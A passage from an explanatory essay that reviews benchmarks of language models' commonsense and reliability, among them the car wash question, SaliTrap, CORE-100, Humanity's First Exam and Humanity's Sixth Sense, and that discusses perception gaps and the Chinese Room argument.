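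Longer reasoning raised scores by about 3 points overall, but its effect varied widely between categories. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 33 points on questions about what a speaker really wants and lost 20 on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word. GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on everyday physics. Tang calls this an "overthinking paradox", but there is hardly enough data to support that claim. The paper reports ten runs per question, while its totals of 300 answers per model imply three. With three runs, each category score would be based on 15 answers, and GPT-5.4's drop in physics would amount to four answers. When Tang ran the same questions in Chinese, both models did slightly worse with longer reasoning, by 3 and 5 points. The safest reading is that longer reasoning made little difference on this test.

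Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but acknowledges that BrainBench has no formal human baseline. This is a serious gap, given that more than a quarter of Rapidata's respondents got the car wash question wrong. It also means that nobody can check the answer key. On three of the questions, no model ever gave the official answer, which could mean that all eight share a blind spot or that the official answers are debatable. Some of the published examples do have debatable answers. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away, and the official answer is to sail, but a boat that needs repairs may not be fit to sail. Another involves googling a home internet outage, which someone could do on a phone.

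### Questions chosen because models fail them

The car wash question became famous because four chatbots got it wrong, and people rarely share questions that chatbots get right. Tang likewise drew the BrainBench categories from earlier tests, online collections of AI failures and exploratory testing. Selecting questions this way makes the gap between models and people look larger than it is.

Suppose a model and a typical person each get 950 out of 1,000 everyday questions right, but miss different ones. If a critic publishes the 50 questions the model missed as a test, the model will score 0% and the person close to 100%, although they did equally well on the full set. A second model that also misses 5% of the 1,000 questions, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, will score about 95% on the critic's test. The test seems to show a huge gap and then rapid progress, even though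 both models are as accurate as the person on the full set.

The effect is strongest when test-makers use models to pick the questions, as in the adversarial filtering behind HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The University of Sydney (2026) describes a simple version in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge whose makers rejected any question an AI could already answer. At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. SimpleBench's makers also meant their questions to be hard for the models of the time, and the early scores are consistent with that. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o Mini scored 10.7%, which is worse than guessing and happens only if something about the wrong options leads the model to choose them.

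The most elaborate recent example is SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that each contain something impossible, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water. The requests also contain plenty of numbers, which invite the model to calculate. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had a strong model attempt each draft request. If it spotted the problem, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. They kept drafts that fooled the model and sounded natural, and favoured the ones that produced the worst failures. The best of the twelve models they then tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models avoided it less than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues state that SaliTrap is meant to expose weaknesses and doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

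### The critics' reply

Critics can still point out that new failures keep turning up. The car wash question spread long after models had passed the older commonsense tests, and SaliTrap appeared when SimpleBench scores were already close to the human average. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that sceptics took the car wash answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all. On this view, developers correct the answer to each embarrassing question once it becomes famous, but don't fix the underlying weakness.

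SaliTrap gives this reply some support. In the example of the thousand questions, the second model did well because its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's. But Wu and colleagues selected requests that one model got wrong, and all twelve models did badly on them. Models evidently share weaknesses, so selection can't fully explain the low scores.

Still, new failures don't prove that models haven't improved. A determined search would also find trick questions that fool most people. Knowing whether failures are getting harder to find would be more informative, but nobody seems to have measured that. Single famous questions are a particularly bad guide to progress. In Opper's poll, Opus 4.6 got the car wash question right and Opus 4.7 got it wrong, yet Opus 4.7 did better on SaliTrap's 1,145 requests, scoring 54.8% to Opus 4.6's 44.5%.

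### Repair or general improvement?

If a developer had patched only the car wash question, the model would still fail new questions with the same structure, such as one about a flat tyre and a tyre shop across the street. Such questions can therefore reveal a patch, but they can't rule out that a model has learned to answer "drive" whenever somebody asks whether to walk or drive. A model like that would get the tyre question right too, without taking account of where the car has to be.

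Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, deal with this by asking each question in two versions. In one, an unstated obstacle rules out the tempting answer. In the other, a small edit removes the obstacle. Someone who walks to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, doesn't need the car. Their measure is

S = P(cautious answer | obstacle present) − P(cautious answer | obstacle removed),

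where the cautious answer is the one that allows for the obstacle, such as "drive". S is 1 for a model that always changes its answer correctly and 0 for one that always says "drive".

Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs, called CORE-100, and fixed the wording of each batch before giving it to any model. In one pair, the versions differ only in that one mentions a couch and the other a lamp. The researchers tested ten models in July 2026, and human raters judged the same pairs.

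| | Cautious answer, obstacle present | Cautious answer, obstacle removed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |

An ordinary test would use only the first column and would rank Opus 4.6 first, with a perfect score. The second column shows that Opus 4.6 was also too cautious: in nearly a fifth of cases, it allowed for obstacles that weren't there. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real obstacle. The human figures somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to discard pairs on which people disagreed.

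Some models still show the car-wash weakness, but others no longer do. On questions where a person had to bring an object along, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of obstacle. GPT-5.4 got 47% of these questions right, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right. When the destination was a tyre shop across the street, the models correctly answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

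A model can be right without taking the car into account, as a separate experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They measured how strongly seven open models leaned towards "walk" or "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for a car wash and for a coffee shop. Distance shouldn't matter for the car wash, since the car has to be there anyway. But in all seven models the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands, and the need for the car only moved the answers somewhat towards driving. Six models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, apparently because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. These models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that reason first.

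Judging proposed fixes also requires pairs. Wu and colleagues report that simple changes to the prompt greatly improved scores on SaliTrap. But every SaliTrap request contains something impossible, so a prompt that made models more likely to flag a problem in any request would also raise the score. When Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved S, and only by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it slightly worse, because it reported more obstacles that didn't exist.

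DeepSeek V4 Pro's results varied greatly with the choice of questions. It slightly outscored the human raters on CORE-100 and correctly answered 96% of the questions in which an object has to be brought along. But it avoided only 14.4% of the traps on SaliTrap, and in Opper's poll it recommended walking to the car wash. The formats differ, since CORE-100 offers two choices and SaliTrap asks for a plan or a calculation. Wu and colleagues also chose SaliTrap's requests because a model had failed them, while Li and colleagues did not choose CORE-100's questions that way. A fix for the famous car wash question can't explain V4 Pro's high score on CORE-100, because the model still got that question wrong.

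That is decent evidence of general ability in one model, on one type of problem. But CORE-100 is far from representative of everyday questions, because half of its basic questions contain a hidden obstacle and most real questions don't. To find out how often models fail where people wouldn't, researchers would have to pick questions at random from those people ask, without checking which ones models get wrong, and give the same questions to a few hundred people.

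## Is a model that answers correctly once able to do so every time?

A model that answers a question correctly once often can't do so every time. When Wunderlich asked 53 models the car wash question ten times each, 15 were right on some tries and wrong on others. Whether such a model passes a single-try test depends on luck.

A chatbot's answers to the same question vary because the program usually draws each next word at random, according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. One different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

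### Two ways to count repeated tries

Researchers have two measures for repeated tries, with confusingly similar names. The share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in *k* tries is pass@k. The share that it answers correctly in all *k* tries is pass^k. If a model has the same probability *p* of being right on every try, and its errors are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

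pass^k = *p*^k

Errors need not be independent, though. Here are two imaginary models that both score 97% on an ordinary test:

| | One try | All 4 tries right | All 16 tries right | At least 1 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 97% of the time on every question | 97% | 89% | 61% | almost 100% |
| Always right on 97 questions in 100, never on the other 3 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

An ordinary score can't distinguish these models. Neither can SimpleBench's, which is an average over five tries.

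Guessing can also produce a high pass@k score. On a question with two options, a program that guesses at random will be right at least once in four tries 94% of the time.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test built around pass^k in November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, argue that most benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how often it fails at easy things. Their exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. One of the public questions comes with a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. (Four.)

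To find out what kinds of easy questions trouble models, Kelly and colleagues started with posts on X and Reddit about elementary mistakes by new models. They compiled 500 trial questions, sorted them into 23 narrow skills, and wrote new seed questions for each skill. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. In May and June 2026, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tried each seed four times, and at least one of those 20 attempts had to be wrong. The 321 seeds that met these conditions were more than twice the number of families in the final exam.

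This filter is much milder than SaliTrap's. If all five models answered a question correctly 97% of the time, their twenty tries would still include an error 46% of the time, so many questions that models nearly always get right could pass. But the filter removes questions that never produce an error, so the exam makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. It may also have favoured OpenAI slightly, because only one of the five models was OpenAI's, while Google and Anthropic had two each.

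Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on families of four questions. The top five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try and solved every family within four tries. Faisal explains that on the main score, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries. The top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, whose predecessor had the top score on SimpleBench, got 73.7%. The weakest model got 18.6%, although it solved at least 98.5% of the families within four tries.

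### A few unstable families

The family score counts sixteen answers, which matters a lot for interpreting it. If it counted only four, the top five's 85.8% would be close to the 89% expected from independent errors, and the errors would seem to be spread evenly. But the scores rule out a four-answer count. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96% on one try and failed 19.5% of families. Under a four-answer rule, it could have failed at most 16% (18% if the 96% is rounded up), even if every error fell in a different family.

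With sixteen answers, the errors are clearly concentrated. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, so independent errors would have left it with a family score of 70%, not 92.4%. The average number of wrong answers in a family that it failed was

16 × 0.022 / 0.076 ≈ 4.6.

Independent errors would mostly have come one at a time, with an average of about 1.2 per failed family.

The top five models' results are close to those of a hypothetical model that never makes a mistake in 85% of the families and is right 80% of the time in the other 15%. That model would score 97% on one try and about 85% on whole families, and it would solve nearly every family within four tries. The real pattern is surely less regular, but the top models seem to be reliable on most of the exam and inconsistent on roughly 20 families.

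Errors in the answer key are probably not the main problem here, though they could explain some failures. A question with a wrong key would usually be impossible to pass, and the top five models solved every family within four tries. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* reports that wrong labels are common in benchmarks and hide models' remaining failures.

A perfect score on a family also doesn't mean that a model will always be right. A model that is right 99% of the time on each question would get sixteen right answers in a row 85% of the time. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide large differences in how often models fail, and that measuring very rare failures takes a great many answers. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tries, a tester would need about 3,000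 right answers in a row.

The exam also tests little common sense. Only four of the 136 families are in the category "Commonsense and Physical Reasoning", which covers basic physics, gravity and the fact that objects still exist when out of sight. Failing one family would lower a model's score in that category by 25 points. Two more families are about cause and effect. By contrast, 79 families include pictures (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*), and most wrong answers came from misreading them.

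### What people scored

Kelly and colleagues say that a majority of people can complete the tasks. Faisal reports that four people answered the seed questions, that a seed stayed in the exam only if at least three of them got it right, and that their average accuracy was 90.8%. That average corresponds to 50 mistakes in 544 answers (four for each of 136 seeds). Since no seed could have more than one mistake, the mistakes must have been on 50 different seeds.

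On a single try, the top five models scored 5 to 7 points higher than the human raters, though this comparison is rough because the models' figure also covers the variants. The raters had to be right only once, so comparing their 90.8% with the models' 85.8% doesn't show that people are more reliable.

If people's errors were independent, people who score 90.8% on one try would answer only 21% of questions correctly on all sixteen tries. Real people would do much better, partly because their errors cluster too and partly because they remember their answers. Someone who has just counted four mugs will say "four" again a minute later, while a model has no record of its earlier tries. To test people the same way, researchers would have to wait between tries until the raters had forgotten their earlier answers.

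### Defining a concept and misusing it

Humanity's First Exam repeats questions that are nearly alike. Using one concept correctly in different tasks is a harder kind of consistency. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which are facades with nothing behind them.

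The argument starts from why exams work for people. No exam can include every question about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and they write *f*\* for the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

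if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them correctly but interprets the concept in a way that no person would.

Mancoridis and colleagues infer that exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. Their result shows that such a match is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. A model could misunderstand haikus in a way no person would and still fail the exam, as long as the misunderstanding led to a wrong answer on the keystone. The exam's validity for models therefore depends on how often they pass the keystone and then misapply the concept.

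To measure this, they used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then decided whether an example fitted the concept, wrote an example under given constraints, and edited an example so that it did or didn't fit. In a separate test for incoherence, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a new query, judged whether it fitted the concept.

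The published rates for classification and incoherence are double the share of errors, so that random guessing would score 1. The table gives the shares without doubling. Its first three columns count only concepts that the model defined correctly.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
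| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | – |

These are high error rates for models that could nearly always give the definition. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the errors partly to incoherence, meaning that a model holds conflicting ideas of the same concept. Their own figures give this explanation little support. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself, yet it misapplied concepts about as often as the others and was among the worst at editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself often and was the best at writing and editing. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes look more like a consistent misunderstanding, or a consistent disagreement with the graders.

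Some of the concepts leave room for disagreement with the graders. The psychology examples included 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists labelled the biases in them. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether an angry post shows a particular bias.

A more basic objection is that people also recite definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understand a concept wouldn't make the mistakes the models made. They support this with examples of the mistakes, which are weaker evidence than a human score on the same tasks would be. They concede that a definition may be too easy a keystone. In a further analysis they required a correct definition plus several correct classifications, and the models did only modestly better on the questions that followed. But that analysis counted a model as understanding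 a concept only if it answered all ten further questions correctly. This criterion is pass^10, and a model that is right 90% of the time on every question would meet it only 35% of the time.

They also devised an automatic procedure that needs no human labels. After a model answers an MMLU question correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers. To catch models that mark every answer correct, the procedure also has the model write and grade slightly wrong answers. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then did not grade that answer as correct. Across nine models, the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time.

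Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. But that holds only if every unexpected grade comes from misunderstanding the concept, and some could come from a slip in working out the answer or from a badly written question. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself only 1.5% of the time in the incoherence test, but its grades were unexpected 33% of the time in the automatic procedure. The two tests use different questions, but a gap that large suggests the automatic procedure also measures something other than whether a model has a coherent concept.

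All these models are now obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about the models that lead Humanity's First Exam. The experiment's method of testing the same concept in several forms is a more lasting contribution, because a model could memorize a concept's definition much more easily than its every use.

### Missing understanding, or an ability that sometimes fails?

One can read inconsistency as proof that a model lacks understanding. Someone who understands what a rhyme is doesn't offer a word that plainly fails to rhyme, and someone who can count mugs can still count them after they are rearranged. The behavioural definition of understanding includes answering reliably when a question is reworded, so every family of reworded questions that a model answers inconsistently counts against it, at least for that kind of question.

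The other reading relies on linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker is able to do, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. People who know a language still stumble over sentences when they are tired or distracted. The raters for Humanity's First Exam made 50 mistakes on easy questions, but nobody would conclude that they can't count or read. By the same standard, a model's slip shouldn't automatically count as proof that it lacks an ability.

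SuperGLUE mostly allowed for people's slips, since majority voting discards individual workers' mistakes. Humanity's First Exam makes no such allowance for models, since a model that slips once in sixteen answers loses credit for the whole family. Majority voting over several tries would help a model whose errors are independent, just as it helps a group of workers, but not a model that lacks the ability, because the same wrong answer would usually win.

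For this reason, intermittent errors are weaker evidence of missing understanding than consistent ones. The top models on Humanity's First Exam solved every family within four tries, which would be very unlikely if they couldn't do some of the tasks at all. Luck could explain some of this on a counting question, where a model that guessed randomly between three, four and five mugs would be right within four tries 80% of the time. But luck could hardly explain a correct list of five colours from a neon sign. On these questions the top models probably have the ability and apply it unreliably. DeepSeek-R1's misuse of concepts is better evidence that something was missing, because the model's answers were consistent with each other.

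The errors also seem too frequent to be occasional slips. GPT-4o contradicted itself about its own examples 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

A model can also have an ability that works only for certain wordings. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested 46 models on instructions and close variants of them, and the largest drop in performance was 61.8%. The family score doesn't separate this problem from random slips. A model gets no credit if it fails one variant on all four tries or if it makes one mistake on each variant. Failing a single variant every time suggests that the model depends on the wording or layout, as in a contrast set, while scattered mistakes suggest that it has the ability but applies it inconsistently.

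If unreliability simply disappeared as models became more capable, it would be weak evidence about whether they understand language. So far it seems to be disappearing slowly, at least when models carry out longer tasks with software tools. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 such systems on two benchmarks and finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. Its definition of reliability includes consistency but also other properties, such as how predictable a system's failures are, so consistency alone may have improved faster.

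## Is the remaining gap about common sense or about seeing?

The evidence suggests the remaining gap is mostly about seeing, if seeing includes judging distances and noticing which detail matters. GPT-6 Astra came within a tenth of a point of the human average on SimpleBench, which describes everyday situations in words. On a newer test that shows such situations in photographs and video clips, it trails people by about 40 points. But the two tests use different questions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the pictures.

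### Humanity's Sixth Sense

Scale AI, which runs AI benchmarks, built the newer test with Elorian, a company that develops visual models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes 522 questions, each about a different photograph or clip. The model answers in its own words, and its answer counts as correct only if it meets every point in a human-written rubric. Most rubrics have one point. Claude Opus 5 grades the answers without seeing the photographs or clips, and it treats the human answer as correct. When two other models regraded a sample, each pair of graders agreed on more than 95% of the answers.

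The question writers had to avoid anything that needs expert knowledge or that a close-up of the picture would settle. Three reviewers in turn then had to accept each question and its answer, and only 522 of 3,466 drafts were accepted. Guo and colleagues describe no step in which they kept questions because a model got them wrong. That makes this test quite different from SaliTrap and means selection against models probably doesn't explain the low scores.

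Twenty people answered the questions under the same conditions and scored 93.1%.

| Area | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | 134 | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% |
| Space and physical objects | 176 | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| Social understanding | 110 | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% |
| Patterns and consequences | 102 | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| All | 522 | 93.1% | 53.6% | 44.6% |

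GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models in the paper. The Scale Labs leaderboard has since added Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%, which is too close to GPT-6 Astra's score to call a real lead. Claude Fable 5.1, which passed the human average on SimpleBench, scored 40.8%.

Elorian has a commercial interest in showing that existing models see badly. But the questions are public, so anyone can check whether they are fair.

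Social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models. They averaged 24.4% there and 34.1% on everything else. Part of the reason is that three quarters of the social questions use video, and nearly all the models scored lower on video than on photographs. Based on the average difference between the two, the higher share of video accounts for about 3 points of the roughly 10-point gap.

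A model can also get a social question wrong because it misreads the scene rather than because it lacks knowledge about people. One question asks who will be served next at an ice cream stand. GPT-6 Astra picked the woman right behind the man at the counter, who would normally be next in a queue. According to the answer key, she was already being served, so the next customer was a bald man in a white shirt. The model apparently knew how queues work but misread who was where in this one.

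### Two wrong answers

One photograph shows horses pulling a plough. The question is whether the chains between the harness and the plough are carrying its weight, judging by how they hang. GPT-6 Astra said no, because the chains "hang slack in drooping curves". The official answer is yes, because the chains are taut and straight.

The model probably didn't lack the everyday knowledge, because it correctly stated that a slack chain isn't pulling anything. It most likely misperceived the chains, though the answer key could also be wrong, since a heavy chain sags a little even under load. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer as GPT-6 Astra, and that each model gave it on all three tries. The models may share a weakness in perception, or the chains may look slacker than the answer key implies.

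Another photograph shows a shelf of law journals. The question is whether two more white volumes would fit in front of a light blue book, before the separator. GPT-6 Astra said no, because the blue book almost touches the separator. The official answer is yes, because there are gaps further along, and someone could straighten the books and push them to the left.

All three explanations are possible this time, so I would not count this answer against the model. The model may have misjudged the gaps. It may have overlooked that people push books along a shelf, much as other models overlooked that the car has to be at the car wash. Or the answer key may require too much, since the question names a particular spot without specifying whether anyone may move the books.

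Debatable answer keys can't explain much of the overall gap, though. People gave the official answer 93.1% of the time, so a typical person can't disagree with it on many questions.

### Sorting the errors by cause

Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label the main cause of 8,573 wrong answers. It attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as misjudging a size or which way someone is facing, and 41% to failures of "latent inference", which means working out something that the scene only implies. Only 5% were errors in reasoning from the right facts.

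These shares are rough, because the labelling model saw only the question, the official answer and the wrong answer, not the picture. They also depend on where perception ends and latent inference begins. The most common single label, at 21%, was for missing the decisive cue, which Guo and colleagues count as latent inference. Counting it as perception would raise perception's share to about 74%. But people spot the decisive cue partly by knowing what to look for, so missing it can also be a failure of common sense.

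Humanity's First Exam supports the same conclusion. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception. Since 58% of the question families include pictures, models were at least about twice as likely to get a question wrong if it had a picture. Extra reasoning also helped far less on visual perception than on text and symbols. We would expect this if models make the error before they start reasoning, because a model that has miscounted the mugs will base any further reasoning on the wrong number.

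On Humanity's Sixth Sense, going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 11 points, Claude Opus 5.5's by 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 3. GPT-6 Astra gained most on social questions (15.5 points), so more reasoning fixed some of its social errors. But on questions about what a person or object can reach, it scored 22% at both settings.

Long reasoning may even make a model rely less on the image. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could judge claims about an image at successive points in its reasoning. Its accuracy fell steadily until it was close to chance. This result may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

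Guo and colleagues got better evidence by giving four models software tools to crop, enlarge and resample the pictures, then testing them on 388 of the questions. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 54.4% to 59.3%. In one clip, Claude Opus 5 had named the wrong winner of a rugby match. With the tools, it enlarged the seconds after the final whistle, found the players who were celebrating, and answered correctly. The tools supplied no new facts about rugby or celebrations. But the models also reasoned far more when using them, with Claude Opus 5 using about 44,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, so the gain isn't purely from better seeing.

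Treating things that overlap in the picture as if they were at the same distance caused 102 errors without the tools and 101 with them. Asked where a light bulb would land if it fell, Claude Opus 5 drew a vertical line down the photograph and concluded that the bulb would hit a man's head. It had also written that a bulb hanging half a metre behind him would miss, so its error was in judging the distance rather than in reasoning about how things fall.

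### Replacing the picture with words

The cleanest way to separate the causes is to give the model an accurate written description of the scene and ask the same question. If it then answers correctly, it had the knowledge but failed to see the scene correctly. Guo and colleagues did not run this test, and it would be hard to run on their questions. A description that calls the chains "taut" gives the answer away, but without that detail the question can't be answered.

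Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, tried the same test on physics and geometry problems, which are easier to put into words. They took problems that models had failed with the diagram and replaced the diagram with a person's description of it. In physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved 61% of the problems it had failed, but the other four models solved only 7 to 19% of theirs. In geometry, the five models solved between 33% and 58%. The models would have solved some of these problems on any second try. Still, the spread shows that the same wrong answer can come from misreading the diagram in one model and from weak physics in another.

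Written descriptions of the pictures made a large difference on abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) used one model to describe each picture and a second to solve the puzzle from the description. A weak model working from a strong model's descriptions did almost as well as the strong model alone. By the researchers' count, about 80% of failures came from errors in perception.

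*MMCL-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new rules from pictures. On a subset of tasks that could be written out, models still got only 75% right when all the evidence was in text. Seeing was therefore a large part of the problem on these tasks but not all of it.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method that doesn't need a full description of the picture. They first checked whether a model recognised the thing in the picture. For a pale tussock moth, they asked if it was one, then tried three wrong names. If the model recognised the moth but got its native region wrong, they asked again with the moth named in the question. All four small open models they tested showed both kinds of failure. The questions tested facts such as where a moth lives, not common sense, but the method might also work for everyday scenes.

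*BabyVision* (2026) keeps the pictures but requires little knowledge. It tests basic visual skills that people develop before they can talk, such as following a line or telling similar shapes apart. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and people scored 94.1%. Poor vision alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one on Humanity's Sixth Sense, though this doesn't prove that it caused that one.

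### Physical common sense in video

The best evidence that the gap isn't only about seeing comes from tests of predicting what will happen next. *PhysVista* (2026) tests models on videos in three stages: the state of objects, what causes what, and whether the events are physically plausible. Models did relatively well at the first stage, especially at locating objects. They did worst at predicting how objects would move and at saying what would have happened if something had been different.

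The models could often say where things were but not what those things would do next, which may reflect a lack of physical common sense or trouble seeing motion. Predicting a ball's path requires seeing its speed and direction, which is harder than seeing its position, so a model that knows how balls bounce would still fail if it misread the motion.

Some models have the opposite problem and rely too much on what they know. Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well and That's a Roadblock to Autonomy* reports that models asked to estimate physical quantities from video used memorised facts instead of what was on the screen. Such a model might give the usual size of a car, whatever the size of the car in the video. It would answer many written questions about cars correctly but guide a robot poorly.

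### What a visual gap says about language

A gap in seeing counts against language understanding only if understanding language requires the knowledge that the models fail to get from pictures. For ordinary written text, it mostly doesn't seem to. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense when Guo and colleagues took the pictures away. A person who couldn't see the pictures would presumably do badly as well, and nobody would doubt that person's English. (Whether words can mean anything to a system that has never perceived the world is a separate dispute.)

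Conversation about things in view is different, because the words alone often don't settle what the speaker means. *TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 questions that each combine a text, a picture and a sound. Any two of the three are meant to leave at least two answers possible. The questions come in groups, and the right answer changes within a group when, for example, the picture or the sound changes.

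The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, close to the 95.1% for people. But it got every question right in only 71.2% of the groups, compared with 91.6% for people. Without answer options, the model answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly, while people still answered 88.4% correctly.

The model also seems to have relied too much on the wording. Given only the text, it solved 42.6% of the groups, more than twice as many as people did, although the text was not supposed to be enough. Its multiple-choice score therefore probably overstates how well it combines what it reads with what it sees and hears.

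## Can a system that learned from text understand what words mean?

A system can probably learn much of what words mean from text alone, because much of a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other words. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether that amounts to understanding. Some argue that no score on SimpleBench or any other test could settle the question, because a system could give all the right answers and still understand nothing.

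### Right answers without understanding

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher John Searle. His paper *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) responded to claims about programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a program might answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers thought that such a program literally understood the story.

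Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he can use the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in reply to others, by shape alone. To the people outside, the symbols are stories, questions and answers, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

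A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

Both versions assume that whoever carries out the steps must share any understanding that results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a counterexample by the philosopher David Cole. Suppose each of your neurons were conscious and thought only in Chinese. None of them would understand English, but together they could produce a person who does. The man's ignorance is therefore weaker evidence against understanding in the room than it seems, though the counterexample doesn't show that the room understands.

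In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the narrower problem of how symbols could have meaning for a system itself, rather than only meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). If you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, every definition leads only to more characters you don't know. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is a connection between words and the things they refer to.

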